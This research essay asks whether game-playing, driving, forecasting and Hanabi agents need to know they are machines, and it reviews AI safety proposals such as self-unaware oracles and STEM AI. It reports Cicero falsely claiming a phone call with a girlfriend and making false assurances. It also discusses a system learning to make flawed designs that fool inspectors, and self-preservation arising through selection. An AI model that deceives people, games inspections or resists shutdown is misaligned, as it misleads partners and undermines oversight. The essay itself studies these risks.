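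Letting the oracle answer at random removes the contradiction. Suppose a program queries the oracle about whether its own probability of outputting 1 is above one half, then does the opposite of what the answer predicts. If the oracle always answers yes, the program always outputs 0, and if it always answers no, the program always outputs 1, so both answers are wrong. If the oracle answers yes half the time, the program outputs 1 half the time. Its probability of outputting 1 is then exactly one half, where the oracle is allowed to answer at random.

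The endless cycle in the deal over Bohemia has the same kind of solution, because the players' predictions of each other are consistent only at the equilibrium, where both randomise.

*Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) shows that an agent with a reflective oracle can have beliefs that contain a grain of truth, even if its world includes other agents as powerful as itself. No ordinary program can fully replace the oracle. But some reflective oracles are limit-computable, meaning a program can keep revising its answers until they are right, though it generally can't tell when that has happened. *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (2025) extends this result to programs with more than two possible outputs.

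Two equally capable players can therefore model each other without contradiction, but the method is impractical in a five-minute turn. In practice, players have to stop after a few levels, and agents in simulations by de Weerd and colleagues lost little by stopping at the second order.

### What competent play requires

A weaker version of the claim holds despite these objections. Suppose Italy faces the same board in two games. In one, Austria trusts Italy and marches with probability 0.8, while in the other, Austria is suspicious and marches with probability 0.1.

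| Italy's order | Austria trusts Italy | Austria is suspicious |
|---|---|---|
| Attack Trieste | 1.4 | −0.7 |
| Keep the promise | 0.8 | 0.1 |

Italy gives up 0.8 points in the second game if it always attacks, and 0.6 in the first if it always keeps its promise. To do well in both, it has to act differently in each, so its decision process must respond to signs of Austria's trust, such as the tone of Austria's messages or where Austria has moved its units.

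A competent player must therefore be sensitive to what others expect, as long as those expectations vary, affect the best action and leave some sign the player can observe. The test proposed at the start is stricter because it also requires a quantity that represents the expectations. The three rules for rock–paper–scissors are sensitive to an opponent's expectations but contain no such quantity. A first-order agent does contain one, and this quantity is most useful in unfamiliar situations or when the agent has to decide what to reveal about itself.

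Neither kind of player needs an explicit description of itself. Even at level 2, Italy only needs to estimate what Austria expects the player with the Italian units to do. That estimate can be accurate without specifying whether the player is a person or a program.

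## Driving, published forecasts and Hanabi compared

In Diplomacy, the player running Italy has to consider private messages, old grudges and promises that nobody enforces to predict what Austria will do. Many other domains where agents react to the solver are simpler. Other drivers react to how a car moves, the public reacts to a published forecast, and partners in the card game Hanabi react to hints. A solver in these domains may need to represent much less about itself.

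### Planning a car's path around another driver's response

Autonomous cars have traditionally predicted where other vehicles will go and then stayed out of their way. Sadigh, Sastry and colleagues (2016), in *Planning for Autonomous Cars that Leverage Effects on Human Actions*, argued that this makes cars defensive and hard for people to read. This approach also ignores that other drivers respond to the car. They will usually slow down if it starts to move into their lane.

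Their planner therefore solves one optimisation problem inside another:

ĉ = argmax over c of Rᶜ(x, c, ĥ(x, c))

ĥ(x, c) ≈ argmax over h of Rʰ(x, c, h)

Here *x* is the current state of the road and both vehicles, *c* is a sequence of steering and acceleration commands for the car, and *h* is a sequence for the human driver. Rᶜ and Rʰ measure how good the result is for the car and the driver. The second line gives the driver's predicted response to a given *c*, and the first gives the *c* that is best for the car after that response.

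The driver's reward is a weighted sum of features such as the distance to other cars and to the edges of the lane. The researchers learned the weights from people's driving using inverse reinforcement learning, a method for finding the reward that best explains observed behaviour. They assumed that drivers usually choose good manoeuvres but sometimes worse ones.

Suppose the car can either merge ahead of a driver in the next lane or wait. In this example, the values are invented: merging is worth 3 if the driver brakes and −10 if the driver doesn't, and waiting is worth 1. A planner that predicts the driver will hold a steady speed will wait. The nested planner predicts that the driver will brake to avoid a crash, so it merges.

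However, the driver may be distracted. If the chance of this is *d*, merging is worth 3(1 − *d*) − 10*d*, or 3 − 13*d*, which is better than waiting only if *d* is below about 15%. *Planning for cars that coordinate with people* (Sadigh, Landolfi and colleagues, 2018) extended the planner so that the car could test whether the driver was attentive, for example by inching forward at an intersection and watching the response. At a 30% chance of distraction, merging immediately is worth −0.9. If a small nudge lowers the payoff by 0.2 but reveals whether the driver is attentive, the car can merge in the 70% of cases where the driver is attentive and wait in the rest, for an average of 2.2.

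Some of the planned manoeuvres resemble signals. At a four-way stop, the planner makes the car back up slightly because this leads the other driver to go first. Nobody programmed this as a signal, and the planner has no separate model of communication.

Sadigh's *Influencing Interactions Between Human Drivers and Autonomous Vehicles* describes the method as an approximate leader–follower (Stackelberg) game, in which the car commits to a path and the driver responds. The simulated driver therefore always knows what the car is about to do and can't be surprised or suspicious. The equivalent in Diplomacy would be letting Austria read Italy's orders before writing its own.

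For this, the car needs to represent little about itself. It has to treat its own planned path as one cause of the driver's behaviour, but it doesn't need to estimate what the driver believes about the car.

### Drivers who formed an opinion of the car

The 2016 user study suggested that the planner could change people's driving in the intended ways. *Towards Human-Centric Evaluation of Interaction-Aware Automated Vehicle Controllers* (Scarì, Siebinga and Zgonnikov, 2025) reports that the 2018 study had only eight participants, who drove in a simulator with a view from above. The 2018 analysis focused mostly on how the car treated attentive and distracted drivers.

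Scarì and colleagues tested a modified version of the planner with 20 people in virtual-reality headsets. The participants drove in pairs, and each completed 40 trials in which one vehicle had to merge onto a highway. In half the trials, the other vehicle was automated, but the researchers had told participants that they would meet only each other.

Cars collided in 3% of trials with the automated car and 1% of trials between people, a difference that wasn't statistically significant. But participants spent significantly longer looking at the automated car and reported feeling safe less often after meeting it.

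The vehicles had different colours, which the instructions didn't mention. Thirteen participants noticed that vehicles of different colours behaved differently, and one described the automated cars as "aggressive, reckless". All 13 said this had affected their own driving. Five took the initiative, for example by speeding up to merge first. Seven became more cautious, and one changed only slightly.

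These drivers had formed expectations from earlier encounters, so the car had a reputation that the planner didn't model. A cautious driver may let the car go first, while another may speed up to get past it. A planner that tracked its reputation might therefore do better, but the experiment didn't test this. The researchers also had to adjust the planner's reward weights for their simulator, which may have caused some of the erratic driving. A question about the colours may have led participants to exaggerate the differences.

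*Courteous Autonomous Cars* (2018) argues that planners based on game theory were making cars more aggressive, and adds a courtesy term to the car's objective.

Drivers may also behave differently if they recognise a car as automated. Scarì and colleagues cite studies in which people followed automated vehicles more closely or accepted shorter gaps around them, often because they expected these vehicles to be predictable. A driver model learned only from encounters between people would not capture this. Engineers could retrain it on encounters with automated cars, which would improve the planner's predictions even if the planner did not explicitly represent that its own car is automated.

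A self-driving car can also misjudge other drivers by overlooking its own influence on them. *Active Probing and Influencing Human Behaviors Via Autonomous Agents* (2023) describes a simulated car that estimates another driver's preferred speed. If the car only watches, it does nothing to trigger a reaction, so it estimates that the driver's preferred speed is no higher than its own. The improved version probes the driver's preferred speed and, if the driver wants to go fast, slows down near a gap in the next lane to encourage the driver to move over.

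### Forecasts that change the outcome

Published forecasts can also affect the behaviour they are meant to predict. Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020), in *Performative Prediction*, provide a general framework for such cases. Let θ be a prediction model and D(θ) the distribution of outcomes after people have reacted to it. If ℓ measures the error, the model's performative risk is

PR(θ) = E[ℓ(Z; θ)], with Z drawn from D(θ)

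The model appears twice because it determines both the predictions and the outcomes used to judge them. This leads to two definitions of a good model:

- A model is **performatively optimal** if no other model has a lower performative risk, counting the reactions that each model would cause.
- A model is **performatively stable** if no other model would have a smaller error on the outcomes that this model causes. Retraining it on those outcomes gives no reason to change it.

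Suppose a website forecasts attendance at a festival, in thousands, and people prefer popular festivals, so a forecast of *p* leads to an average attendance of 10 + *p*/2. The website first forecasts 0, and attendance averages 10. It then forecasts 10, which raises the average to 15, and a forecast of 15 raises it to 17.5. The gap to 20 halves each time, and a forecast of 20 produces an average attendance of 20.

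The forecaster reaches this stable forecast without modeling how its forecasts affect the public. It only has to keep replacing its forecast with the latest average, which already includes the public's reaction.

With squared error, the stable forecast is also optimal if the forecast doesn't change how widely attendance varies around its average. If that variance is *v*, the performative risk is

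*v* + (10 + *p*/2 − *p*)² = *v* + (10 − *p*/2)²

This is lowest when *p* is 20. Knowing about its influence could help the forecaster get there sooner, but not find a better forecast.

Perdomo and colleagues prove that retraining converges if the error function is smooth and curves upwards strongly enough, and outcomes don't react too strongly to the model. If average attendance were 10 + 1.5*p* when the forecast is *p*, retraining from a forecast of 0 would give forecasts of 10, 25 and 47.5, and they would keep growing.

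### When a stable forecast is a poor one

Stable and optimal forecasts often differ. For example, suppose a forecaster publishes a probability *p* that depositors will rush to withdraw their money from a bank. The forecast frightens them, so the actual probability of a bank run is 0.1 + 0.8*p*.

| Published probability | Actual probability | Expected squared error |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 10% | 0.10 |
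| 50% | 50% | 0.25 |
| 100% | 90% | 0.10 |

Starting from 0%, retraining gives forecasts of 10%, 18% and 24.4%, and converges on 50%. That forecast is stable and matches the actual probability. It also has the largest expected error of any forecast, because it makes the outcome as uncertain as a coin toss.

*Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (2025) shows more generally that a predictor can be well calibrated, meaning that events occur as often as it predicts, while its performative risk is as high as possible.

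In this example, forecasts of 0% and 100% both minimize the expected error, even though the bank will probably survive after one and fail after the other. A forecaster judged only by this error would have no reason to prefer the forecast that saves the bank.

One objection raised to *The Self-Unaware AI Oracle* is that a predictor often does better if it knows it affects the world. That knowledge would help with the bank but wouldn't improve the final festival forecast. *Learning In Reverse Causal Strategic Environments With Ramifications on Two Sided Markets* (2024) notes that stable points are generally not optimal, so the festival is a special case.

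Even an optimal forecast doesn't strictly require a model of one's influence. *Outside the Echo Chamber* (Miller, Perdomo and Zrnic, 2021) mentions earlier work with algorithms that try different models and compare the resulting errors. A forecaster could learn this way that extreme predictions about the bank have smaller errors, without representing why, but it would have to experiment with real depositors.

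A forecaster that did model its influence could treat its prediction as a cause of the outcome. *Anticipating Performativity by Predicting from Predictions* (2022) studies cases in which a model affects outcomes only through its predictions. People's reactions then depend on the published number, regardless of how the model produced it. The forecaster's reputation may determine how strongly they react, but the forecaster can estimate that strength from past data.

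People may instead react to the rule behind the predictions. If a bank uses a known formula to approve loans, for example, applicants may change whatever the formula measures. Miller and colleagues note that the optimal rule here corresponds to the solution of a leader–follower game. This game has the same structure as Sadigh's planner, with the bank in place of the car and the applicants in place of the driver.

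### Private conventions in Hanabi

In Hanabi, two to five players cooperate to build five stacks of cards, one for each colour, in order from 1 to 5. They can see each other's cards but not their own. On each turn, a player plays a card, discards one, or uses one of the team's eight hint tokens to point out all the cards of one colour or number in another player's hand. Discarding a card restores a token. The team can score up to 25 points, but scores nothing if it makes three mistakes.

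In Hanabi, a hint that a card is green gives the recipient what *Off-Belief Learning* (Hu, Lerer and colleagues, 2021) calls grounded information. If the players hint at a card's colour only when the card is safe to play, the hint also means "play this card". This extra meaning is a convention, and it works only if both players know it.

In Hanabi, as in Diplomacy, self-play tends to produce conventions that outsiders can't understand. *Improving Zero-Shot Coordination Performance Based on Policy Similarity* (2023) gives the example of using the hint "blue" to tell a partner to play the leftmost card.

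Hu and colleagues use a smaller game to illustrate the problem. Alice sees whether a hidden pet is a cat or a dog, and Bob has to guess. A correct guess earns the team 10 points and a wrong one loses 10. Alice can turn on a light, give up 5 points to let Bob see the pet, or end the game and take 1 point. Bob can also decline to guess and take half a point.

In self-play, Alice and Bob learn to use the light as a code, but in some training runs "on" means cat and in others it means dog. Pairs from different runs therefore earn 10 points about half the time and lose 10 the rest of the time. Showing Bob the pet always earns 5 points, even if Alice and Bob were not trained together.

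### Learning without a private code

Off-belief learning trains agents to find the safer solution. It separates how they interpret past moves from how they expect everyone to play in future:

V⁰→¹(τᵢ) = E[V¹(τ)], with τ drawn from B⁰(τᵢ)

Here τᵢ is everything player *i* has observed, and τ is a possible full history of the game, including the cards *i* can't see. B⁰ gives the probability of each history if all past moves came from an initial policy, usually random play. V¹ is the expected score if everyone follows the new policy from then on.

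A random player would be as likely to turn on the light for a cat as for a dog, so Bob learns nothing from the light. He would take the half point. Alice would do better to end the game for 1 point, and best to give up points to show him the pet. She can still plan for Bob to act well on what he sees.

This produces a level-1 agent, which relies only on grounded information. A level-2 agent interprets past moves as if level-1 agents had made them, so it can infer that a partner who avoided an apparently good move probably had a reason. Repeating the process adds further conventions in a fixed order. In theory, separately trained agents with the same initial policy and settings should always arrive at the same final policy.

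The table gives average scores in two-player Hanabi. The SAD agents were trained by ordinary self-play. Other-play prevents agents from giving special meanings to interchangeable features such as colours. In k-level reasoning, each agent learns to play with the agent one level below. The colour bot has learned to communicate through colour hints, and the clone bot imitates human players from an online game site.

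| Agent | With itself | With separately trained versions | With the colour bot | With the clone bot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAD | 23.97 | 2.52 | 0.18 | 0.83 |
| Other-play | 24.14 | 21.77 | 4.05 | 8.55 |
| K-level reasoning | 16.97 | 17.17 | 12.36 | 13.03 |
| Off-belief learning, level 1 | 20.92 | 20.85 | 13.21 | 13.56 |
| Off-belief learning, level 4 | 24.10 | 23.76 | 21.78 | 16.76 |

The SAD agents used different neural networks, so their scores aren't directly comparable, but the drop from 23.97 to 2.52 is too large to dismiss. Level-1 agents scored almost 21 points without conventions, and level-4 agents played about as well with separately trained agents that used the same method as with copies of themselves.

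Higher levels didn't help with every partner. With a bot that communicates through number hints, the score fell from 15.99 at level 2 to 14.46 at level 4. Other-play scored 22.81 with this bot, but the researchers had chosen the bot from their own other-play agents.

During training, an off-belief agent learns how partners will respond if they interpret its moves according to the initial policy, so its assumption about how others see it is fixed. The finished agent chooses the move with the highest learned value and doesn't have to calculate what its partner believes. Hu and colleagues didn't test whether its network contains an estimate of those beliefs.

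An agent can also learn suitable habits by imitating people. In three-player Hanabi, a team of clone bots scored 17.46, while off-belief agents scored at most 14.09 when paired with clone bots. The clone bots had the advantage of shared habits, but the result shows that a team can coordinate fairly well by copying human play.

These tests used imitations of people rather than real partners. Hu and colleagues also acknowledge that people can adapt to a partner and develop new conventions during a game, which their method doesn't capture. Later research on unfamiliar partners includes *K-level Reasoning for Zero-Shot Coordination in Hanabi* (2022), which revisits one of the methods in the table, and *A Generalist Hanabi Agent* (2025).

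### The four domains side by side

The last column gives the least self-representation that appears to be enough for good results, based on the experiments and worked examples. A solver may do better with more.

| Domain | Repeated contact | Private communication | Whether the solver's identity matters | Least self-representation that works |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Driving | Usually brief, but people can learn to recognise a type of car | None; other drivers see the car's movements | Yes, if drivers recognise the car or know it is automated | The car's planned path, as a cause of the driver's response |
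| Published forecasts | Yes, if the forecaster retrains on new outcomes | None; the forecast is public | Only if it changes how strongly people react | None for a stable forecast; for an optimal one, trial and error or a model of the forecast's effect |
| Hanabi | Many turns with the same partners | None; everyone sees the hints | Mainly through the conventions partners expect | With strangers, habits learned from people or from a fixed assumption about how partners read one's moves |
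| Full-press Diplomacy | Many turns with the same players | Yes, and players may lie | Yes; people lied more to Cicero and trusted it less | Sensitivity to signs of each player's trust, without necessarily a separate estimate of it |

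## Whether a player can be kept from knowing what it is

Some drivers treat an automated car differently from one driven by a person, and people who knew that Cicero was in their games lied to it more than to each other. A solver might do better among such agents if it knew it was a machine. Cicero reached human level without knowing this, partly because its developers kept the other players from finding out that it was a machine.

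### What Cicero had instead of self-knowledge

The input to Cicero's dialogue model includes even the number of seconds since the last message, according to the *Supplementary Materials for Human-level play in the game of Diplomacy*. But nothing in the input indicates that the player is a program. The internet text the model first learned from probably mentioned chatbots, but the model had no information connecting them with the player called Austria or France.

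Cicero learned Diplomacy from games between people, so it wrote as if it were a human player. It also imitated their chat about things outside the game, such as their personal lives, earlier games and problems with the website. Cicero had no information about any of these, so it made things up. To reduce this, the developers blocked roughly 100 words and phrases, such as "timezone", "previous game" and "internet", which they had collected from games between copies of Cicero.

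Some made-up statements still reached other players. Park and colleagues describe a game in which Cicero's infrastructure failed for ten minutes. When Cicero came back, a human player asked where it had been, and it said it was on the phone with its girlfriend. Park and colleagues call this a bald-faced lie and suggest that it may have helped Cicero by making it seem human and so gaining the player's trust.

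Cicero probably wasn't covering up the failure deliberately, because its published design gives the dialogue model no information about such failures. An intent contains only orders, so the planner can't have chosen the excuse. More likely, the model had learned it from people, who often blame a phone call after disappearing from an online game. A truthful answer would have required Cicero to know about itself as a machine, and would have revealed to the other players that it was not human.

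The researchers noted that an unnatural rhythm of messages might also reveal that a player isn't human, and they trained a model on human games to predict when to write and to whom. But their records didn't include when each turn began and ended, so the model often scheduled messages too close to the deadline or even after it. They therefore used it only to decide whether to write. Cicero then sent the message after 15 seconds or after the time it needed to plan and write, whichever was longer. A person's timing is probably less regular, but no message during the league games suggested that anyone had noticed.

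Each of Cicero's conversations in the league ran on its own machine. A message from Germany interrupted the machine writing to Germany, but not the one writing to England. The machines formed one player only because they worked from the same record of messages and orders under one country's name. The dialogue model had no description of this arrangement, so it couldn't have explained any resulting delay or contradiction.

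### Why this ignorance cost Cicero so little

The website webDiplomacy tells its users that it takes part in AI research and that some types of game include AI players. Players in the league didn't know which of their games included an AI. Bakhtin and colleagues revealed Cicero's identity after the research ended, and asked for permission before publishing anyone's conversations with it.

The researchers didn't tell players that Cicero was a program, partly to find out whether it could pass as human and partly to keep players from favouring or targeting it. In the no-press experiments, some players had tried to identify the program in their game so they could attack it, though they often couldn't tell it apart from the other players.

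Conversation gave people in the league more chances to notice that Cicero was an AI, and Cicero did make odd mistakes. Bakhtin and colleagues suspect that these raised little suspicion because the players were short of time and people sometimes make similar mistakes.

Cicero therefore lost little by planning as if it were a person. The other players believed it was one, so a model trained on how people treat each other could predict their behavior fairly well.

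That changes once players suspect a program. Return to the deal over Bohemia, and suppose Austria marches with probability 0.8 if it takes Italy for a person and 0.3 if it takes Italy for a program. If *r* is the probability that Austria gives to Italy being a program, the chance that Austria marches is

*p* = 0.8 − 0.5*r*

Italy gains more by attacking than by keeping its promise only if *p* is above one half, so only if *r* is below 0.6.

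Suppose Austria knows that one of the other six players is a program, so it starts with *r*, the probability that Italy is the program, at one sixth. If a program contradicts itself in 30% of conversations and a person in 10%, each contradiction by Italy triples the odds that it is the program. One contradiction raises *r* to about 38%, and a second raises it to 64%. The chance that Austria marches is then about 48%, and Italy should keep its promise. If Italy assumes that everyone takes it for a person, it still expects Austria to march 80% of the time, so it attacks.

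Italy's decision depends on what Austria suspects, whether or not Austria is right. A person whom Austria mistook for a program should also keep the promise. But knowing what it is helps a player predict whom the others will suspect. A program that knows it is a program can expect its timing and contradictions to look strange, and can prepare for the other players to attack its units if they try to find the bot.

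Cicero didn't have to account for being a program because its developers had already done so, by keeping its presence secret and blocking the phrases most likely to lead it to make up stories.

Developers will not always be able to hide that a player is an AI. The *Supplementary Materials* mention existing rules that require bots to identify themselves in commercial or political settings. Park and colleagues want "bot-or-not" laws that would require AI systems and their outputs to be clearly distinguishable from people. Under such a rule, every partner would know from the start that they were dealing with an AI, and a model of how people treat each other would predict the partners' behavior less accurately.

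### Doing without models of people

Cicero's ignorance was mostly a by-product of its training, but some researchers have proposed limiting what an AI system knows as a safety measure. In *Thoughts on Human Models* (2019), Kumar and Garrabrant focus on what a system knows about people. They use "human models" to mean any attempt to learn people's preferences or imitate their thinking, such as by predicting whether people would approve of an outcome.

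One of their main concerns is that human models make it harder to check a system's work. They imagine an AI that designs a city's transport network. Its developers first test it on invented cities, and the designs look good. This is fairly strong evidence that the designs are good if the system has no model of people. A system with such a model may have learned what convinces people, so its designs could look good without being good.

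An invented example shows how much this could matter. Suppose 20 of every 100 designs are good, and the inspectors accept 90% of good designs and 10% of bad ones. They accept 18 good designs and 8 bad ones, so 69% of the accepted designs are good. Now suppose the system has learned what inspectors look for, and they accept 60% of its bad designs. They accept 48 bad designs along with the 18 good ones, so the share of accepted designs that are good falls to 27%.

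Avoiding human models doesn't completely remove this problem. If developers keep repairing a system until they see no more flaws, they may be selecting for flaws they can't see. Kumar and Garrabrant expect this pressure to be weaker, because it acts only when people inspect and change the system, not throughout its search for a solution.

They also worry that a small programming error could turn a system that models people accurately into one that manipulates them, because the two are close in design. An error that reverses a system's goal is likely to have worse results if the goal concerns human preferences than if it concerns puzzles. A detailed enough simulation of a person might also be able to suffer.

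The post offers suggestions rather than a finished design. It favours kinds of training less likely to produce models of humans, such as training in computer-generated environments instead of on human text and video. It also calls for more work on safety methods that don't depend on understanding people, such as limiting a system's side effects.

Kumar and Garrabrant describe several difficulties with their idea. Even an abstract puzzle contains some information about the people who wrote it, and a transport network has to suit its passengers. Without a model of people, a system also can't work out what a vague request means, so someone has to specify the task exactly, and such specifications usually leave out things people care about. Kumar and Garrabrant conclude that designers should decide early whether to use human models, because a system should model people either very well or not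 at all.

A later counterargument is that this approach could make the system less safe overall because it gives up some human oversight. If people inspect and correct a system's reasoning during training, the system will probably learn about them in order to satisfy them.

A system without human models could still learn that it is a program, because the proposal restricts only what it knows about people.

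### A predictor with no concept of itself

*The Self-Unaware AI Oracle*, by the researcher Steven Byrnes, takes almost the opposite approach. Byrnes would let a system learn whatever it can about people from the internet, but nothing about itself. The system would learn by predicting hidden parts of its data, as a language model does. Users who wanted a cure for cancer would ask it for the least improbable scenario in which someone discovers one within ten years, then try the treatment in the answer.

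In Byrnes's example, the system runs on a supercomputer in Mexico. It may read news stories about an AI project on that supercomputer and predict what the project will do, but it won't conclude that it is the project. Byrnes suggests enforcing this by labelling some variables as knowledge of the world and others as self-knowledge, and preventing the two from mixing.

The system may still predict its own answers. After its success with cancer, users might ask for a cure for Alzheimer's disease, and the system might predict that scientists in Mexico will find one by asking their oracle. If it wrongly believed that this oracle manipulates people, it could predict a manipulative answer, which its users would then read. Byrnes thinks this belief is extremely unlikely, but recommends asking for a scenario in which the discoverers have no access to any AI oracle.

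*Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) develops a similar idea for large language models. It recommends choosing the conditions of a prediction so that the model predicts what humans would produce rather than what a malign AI would. It calls this the "safest known way" to get human-level and slightly superhuman work from such models.

In the comments on *The Self-Unaware AI Oracle*, one reader agreed that a self-unaware oracle would probably be safe, but said that nobody knows how to build one. The reader expected two of Byrnes's three examples, a future language model and a system resembling the human brain, to develop models of themselves. Byrnes conceded that his third example, an idealised search for the program that best predicts the data, was also uncertain because that program might model itself.

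Another reader suggested that a system would not learn what it is if it never received data it had influenced, but doubted that anyone could clean the data well enough. This reader had worked for a company that removed personal details from advertising data. The cleaned data met the legal standard, but the company later found that it could still narrow any customer's identity down to about three people.

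Byrnes replied that his plan doesn't need clean data. To affect the world on purpose, a system has to know both what it is doing and what happens as a result. He would block only the first kind of knowledge, and he sees blocking it as a problem of secure hardware and software.

Another objection is that a system can come to preserve itself without knowing that it exists. Suppose many organisations run oracles, and a few happen to give answers that persuade their owners to keep them running. Those oracles will last longest, and new projects may copy them. Byrnes accepts that such selection can shape behaviour, as it does in bacteria, but considers it much easier to control than a system that plans its actions by predicting their effects on the world.

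Byrnes soon presented the idea as part of a broader approach in *Self-Supervised Learning and AGI Safety*, where he calls the oracle "a rather extreme example" of a system whose training produces little more than a model of the world.

### Confining a system to science and mathematics

A simple way to keep a system from modelling people is to train it on problems that don't require it to. STEM AI, a 2020 proposal, would train a system only on abstract problems in science, engineering and mathematics. Developers would use transparency tools, which show what a network is computing, to check that the system models nothing outside those problems. Without detailed models of human behaviour, the system should be much worse at tricking people.

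This restriction might not be enough. While working on an engineering problem, the system could create a second system that does think about the outside world. The most capable STEM systems might also pursue goals that conflict with human interests. Developers could try to prevent a system from pursuing goals at all, or make it consider only the immediate task, but both approaches require good enough transparency tools.

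A STEM system could be extremely valuable for problems such as protein folding. It couldn't negotiate or persuade, and it couldn't directly help researchers make other AI systems act as people want, because that requires thinking about people. It might increase the danger by making powerful AI easier to build but no easier to control. Developers could use it to develop technologies that might help with safety, such as simulating a human brain, but it is unclear how much this would achieve.

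The table compares what the three proposals and Cicero leave out.

| System | Models of people | Estimate of how people see it | Information that it is a machine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cicero | Yes | Partly, for the country it plays | Not provided |
| System without human models | No | No | Not ruled out |
| Self-unaware oracle | Yes | Only as one AI project among others | May describe the system, but not as "me" |
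| STEM AI | No | No | Outside its subject matter |

### How a system could find out

A system can learn what it is from its training data, because the internet contains a lot of text about AI. A designer could delete that text, which would mainly weaken the system's predictions about AI and its effects. Indirect clues would be harder to remove, as the advertising company's experience suggests. Leaving out all human data would be more thorough but would weaken the system far more. DORA learned no-press Diplomacy without human games and scored about half as much as Diplodocus in games with people. In the full game, a system trained that way wouldn't share a language with the other players.

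Cicero's training data gave it a false description of itself. The messages in that data were written by people with phones, partners and time zones, and the model imitated them. Blocking these personal claims probably did little harm to Cicero's play, since they were of no use to its planner.

Other agents can also tell a system what it is. In Diplomacy, a player may write to the system playing Italy that it is obviously a bot. A designer could delete such messages before the system reads them, but the system would then miss a warning that the accuser may not cooperate.

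Suppose half of all Austrian players believe Italy is a program and march with probability 0.3, while the rest march with probability 0.8. If Italy can tell which kind it faces, it attacks the second group, who trust it, and keeps its promise to the first, for an average of 0.85 points. If the designer's filter hides the difference, Italy has only the average probability of 0.55 to go on. Its best strategy is then to always attack, which earns an average of 0.65 points.

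Even then, the other players' orders remain visible. If several players attack Italy in game after game, a system that learns from its games may infer that something about Italy's player provokes them. Hiding the system's identity from the other players avoids this, because they have no reason to treat it differently. This worked for Cicero in the league with little apparent downside, but it fails once someone guesses correctly.

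A system can also get information from its own past behaviour. Cicero reads its earlier messages and tends to imitate their style, so one short or incoherent message makes others more likely. The developers therefore blocked exact repeats within a turn. They also blocked messages under 20 characters that opened a turn's conversation with a player or followed another short message.

At the start of a game, Cicero had no earlier messages to imitate, so its developers inserted two messages written by Diplomacy experts into its record, as if it had already sent them to other players. In a blind test on 121 pairs of messages, evaluators preferred the message Cicero produced with these examples in 73% of cases.

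The inserted messages show that a designer can improve a system's play by falsifying part of its record. Deleting the whole record would be much more harmful, because Cicero would lose track of its promises. Even with the record, it sometimes contradicted itself, as when it objected to an Italian move it had suggested.

Cicero's record describes it as a country rather than a machine, and its published design has no way to carry clues about what it is from one game to the next. A system that kept training on its own games could gather such clues. Its designer could leave those games out, but the system would then learn less about how people respond to it. Retraining on that response can improve predictions even if the system never represents its own influence, as the festival forecast showed.

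### Exclude reactive domains, or hide only the machine?

The stricter policy would keep systems out of reactive domains if they are meant not to know what they are. When people treat machines differently, a system would play better if it knew it was a machine, so training rewards it for working this out from accusations, attacks or its own odd timing. The designer has to block every clue, because the system may need only a few. A theorem prover has no such incentive, because knowing what it is doesn't help it find a proof.

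This policy would rule out negotiation, driving and many public forecasts. It is also hard to tell which other tasks it would exclude. For example, passengers respond to the design of a transport network, even though designing one looks like pure engineering.

A looser policy would let the system model the role it plays, including what others expect of that role, and hide from it only the fact that a machine is playing. Cicero is the best evidence that this can work. It simulated the power it was playing, such as Italy or France, as each partner might see it, and those calculations used no information about computers.

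If other players suspect that a program is playing, the designer could add that suspicion to the role. Italy would receive an estimate of the probability Austria assigns to Italy being played by a program. Italy could use this estimate like any other rumour about itself, without treating the rumour as true. In the example above, this would recover the 0.2 points that Italy loses when a filter hides the accusations.

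But this also makes it harder to keep the player from knowing what it is. Byrnes argues that no amount of third-person information can produce a first-person perspective, so his oracle could read about the project in Mexico without recognising itself. But a Diplomacy player has to treat Italy as the country whose orders it chooses. If it learns that Italy's player is probably a program, it can easily infer that it is probably a program itself. It would then start to model itself, as Byrnes concedes agents would.

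Cicero was unlikely to infer from other players' attacks that it was an AI, because its planner dealt only with orders. A general-purpose language model might infer this within a single game, because it has read about AI and can reason in writing about why everyone is attacking it. It may not need to if its instructions mention "AI models like you", as Kim's did.

The looser policy also does little to prevent manipulation. Cicero could give false assurances, whether or not they count as lies, without knowing that it was a program. To mislead England, a player needs to predict England's reactions, and facts about the player's own hardware don't help with that. Hiding those facts matters more for other risks, such as a system resisting shutdown or tampering with the computer it runs on.

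The looser policy seems sufficient for a specialised player like Cicero, which plays short games with partners who don't know what it is. It is much less convincing for a general system that keeps learning among people who know or suspect that it is a machine. The designer would be trying to hide from the system a fact that the other players keep revealing. Excluding the system from domains where other agents react to it would be safer, even if that made it much less useful.
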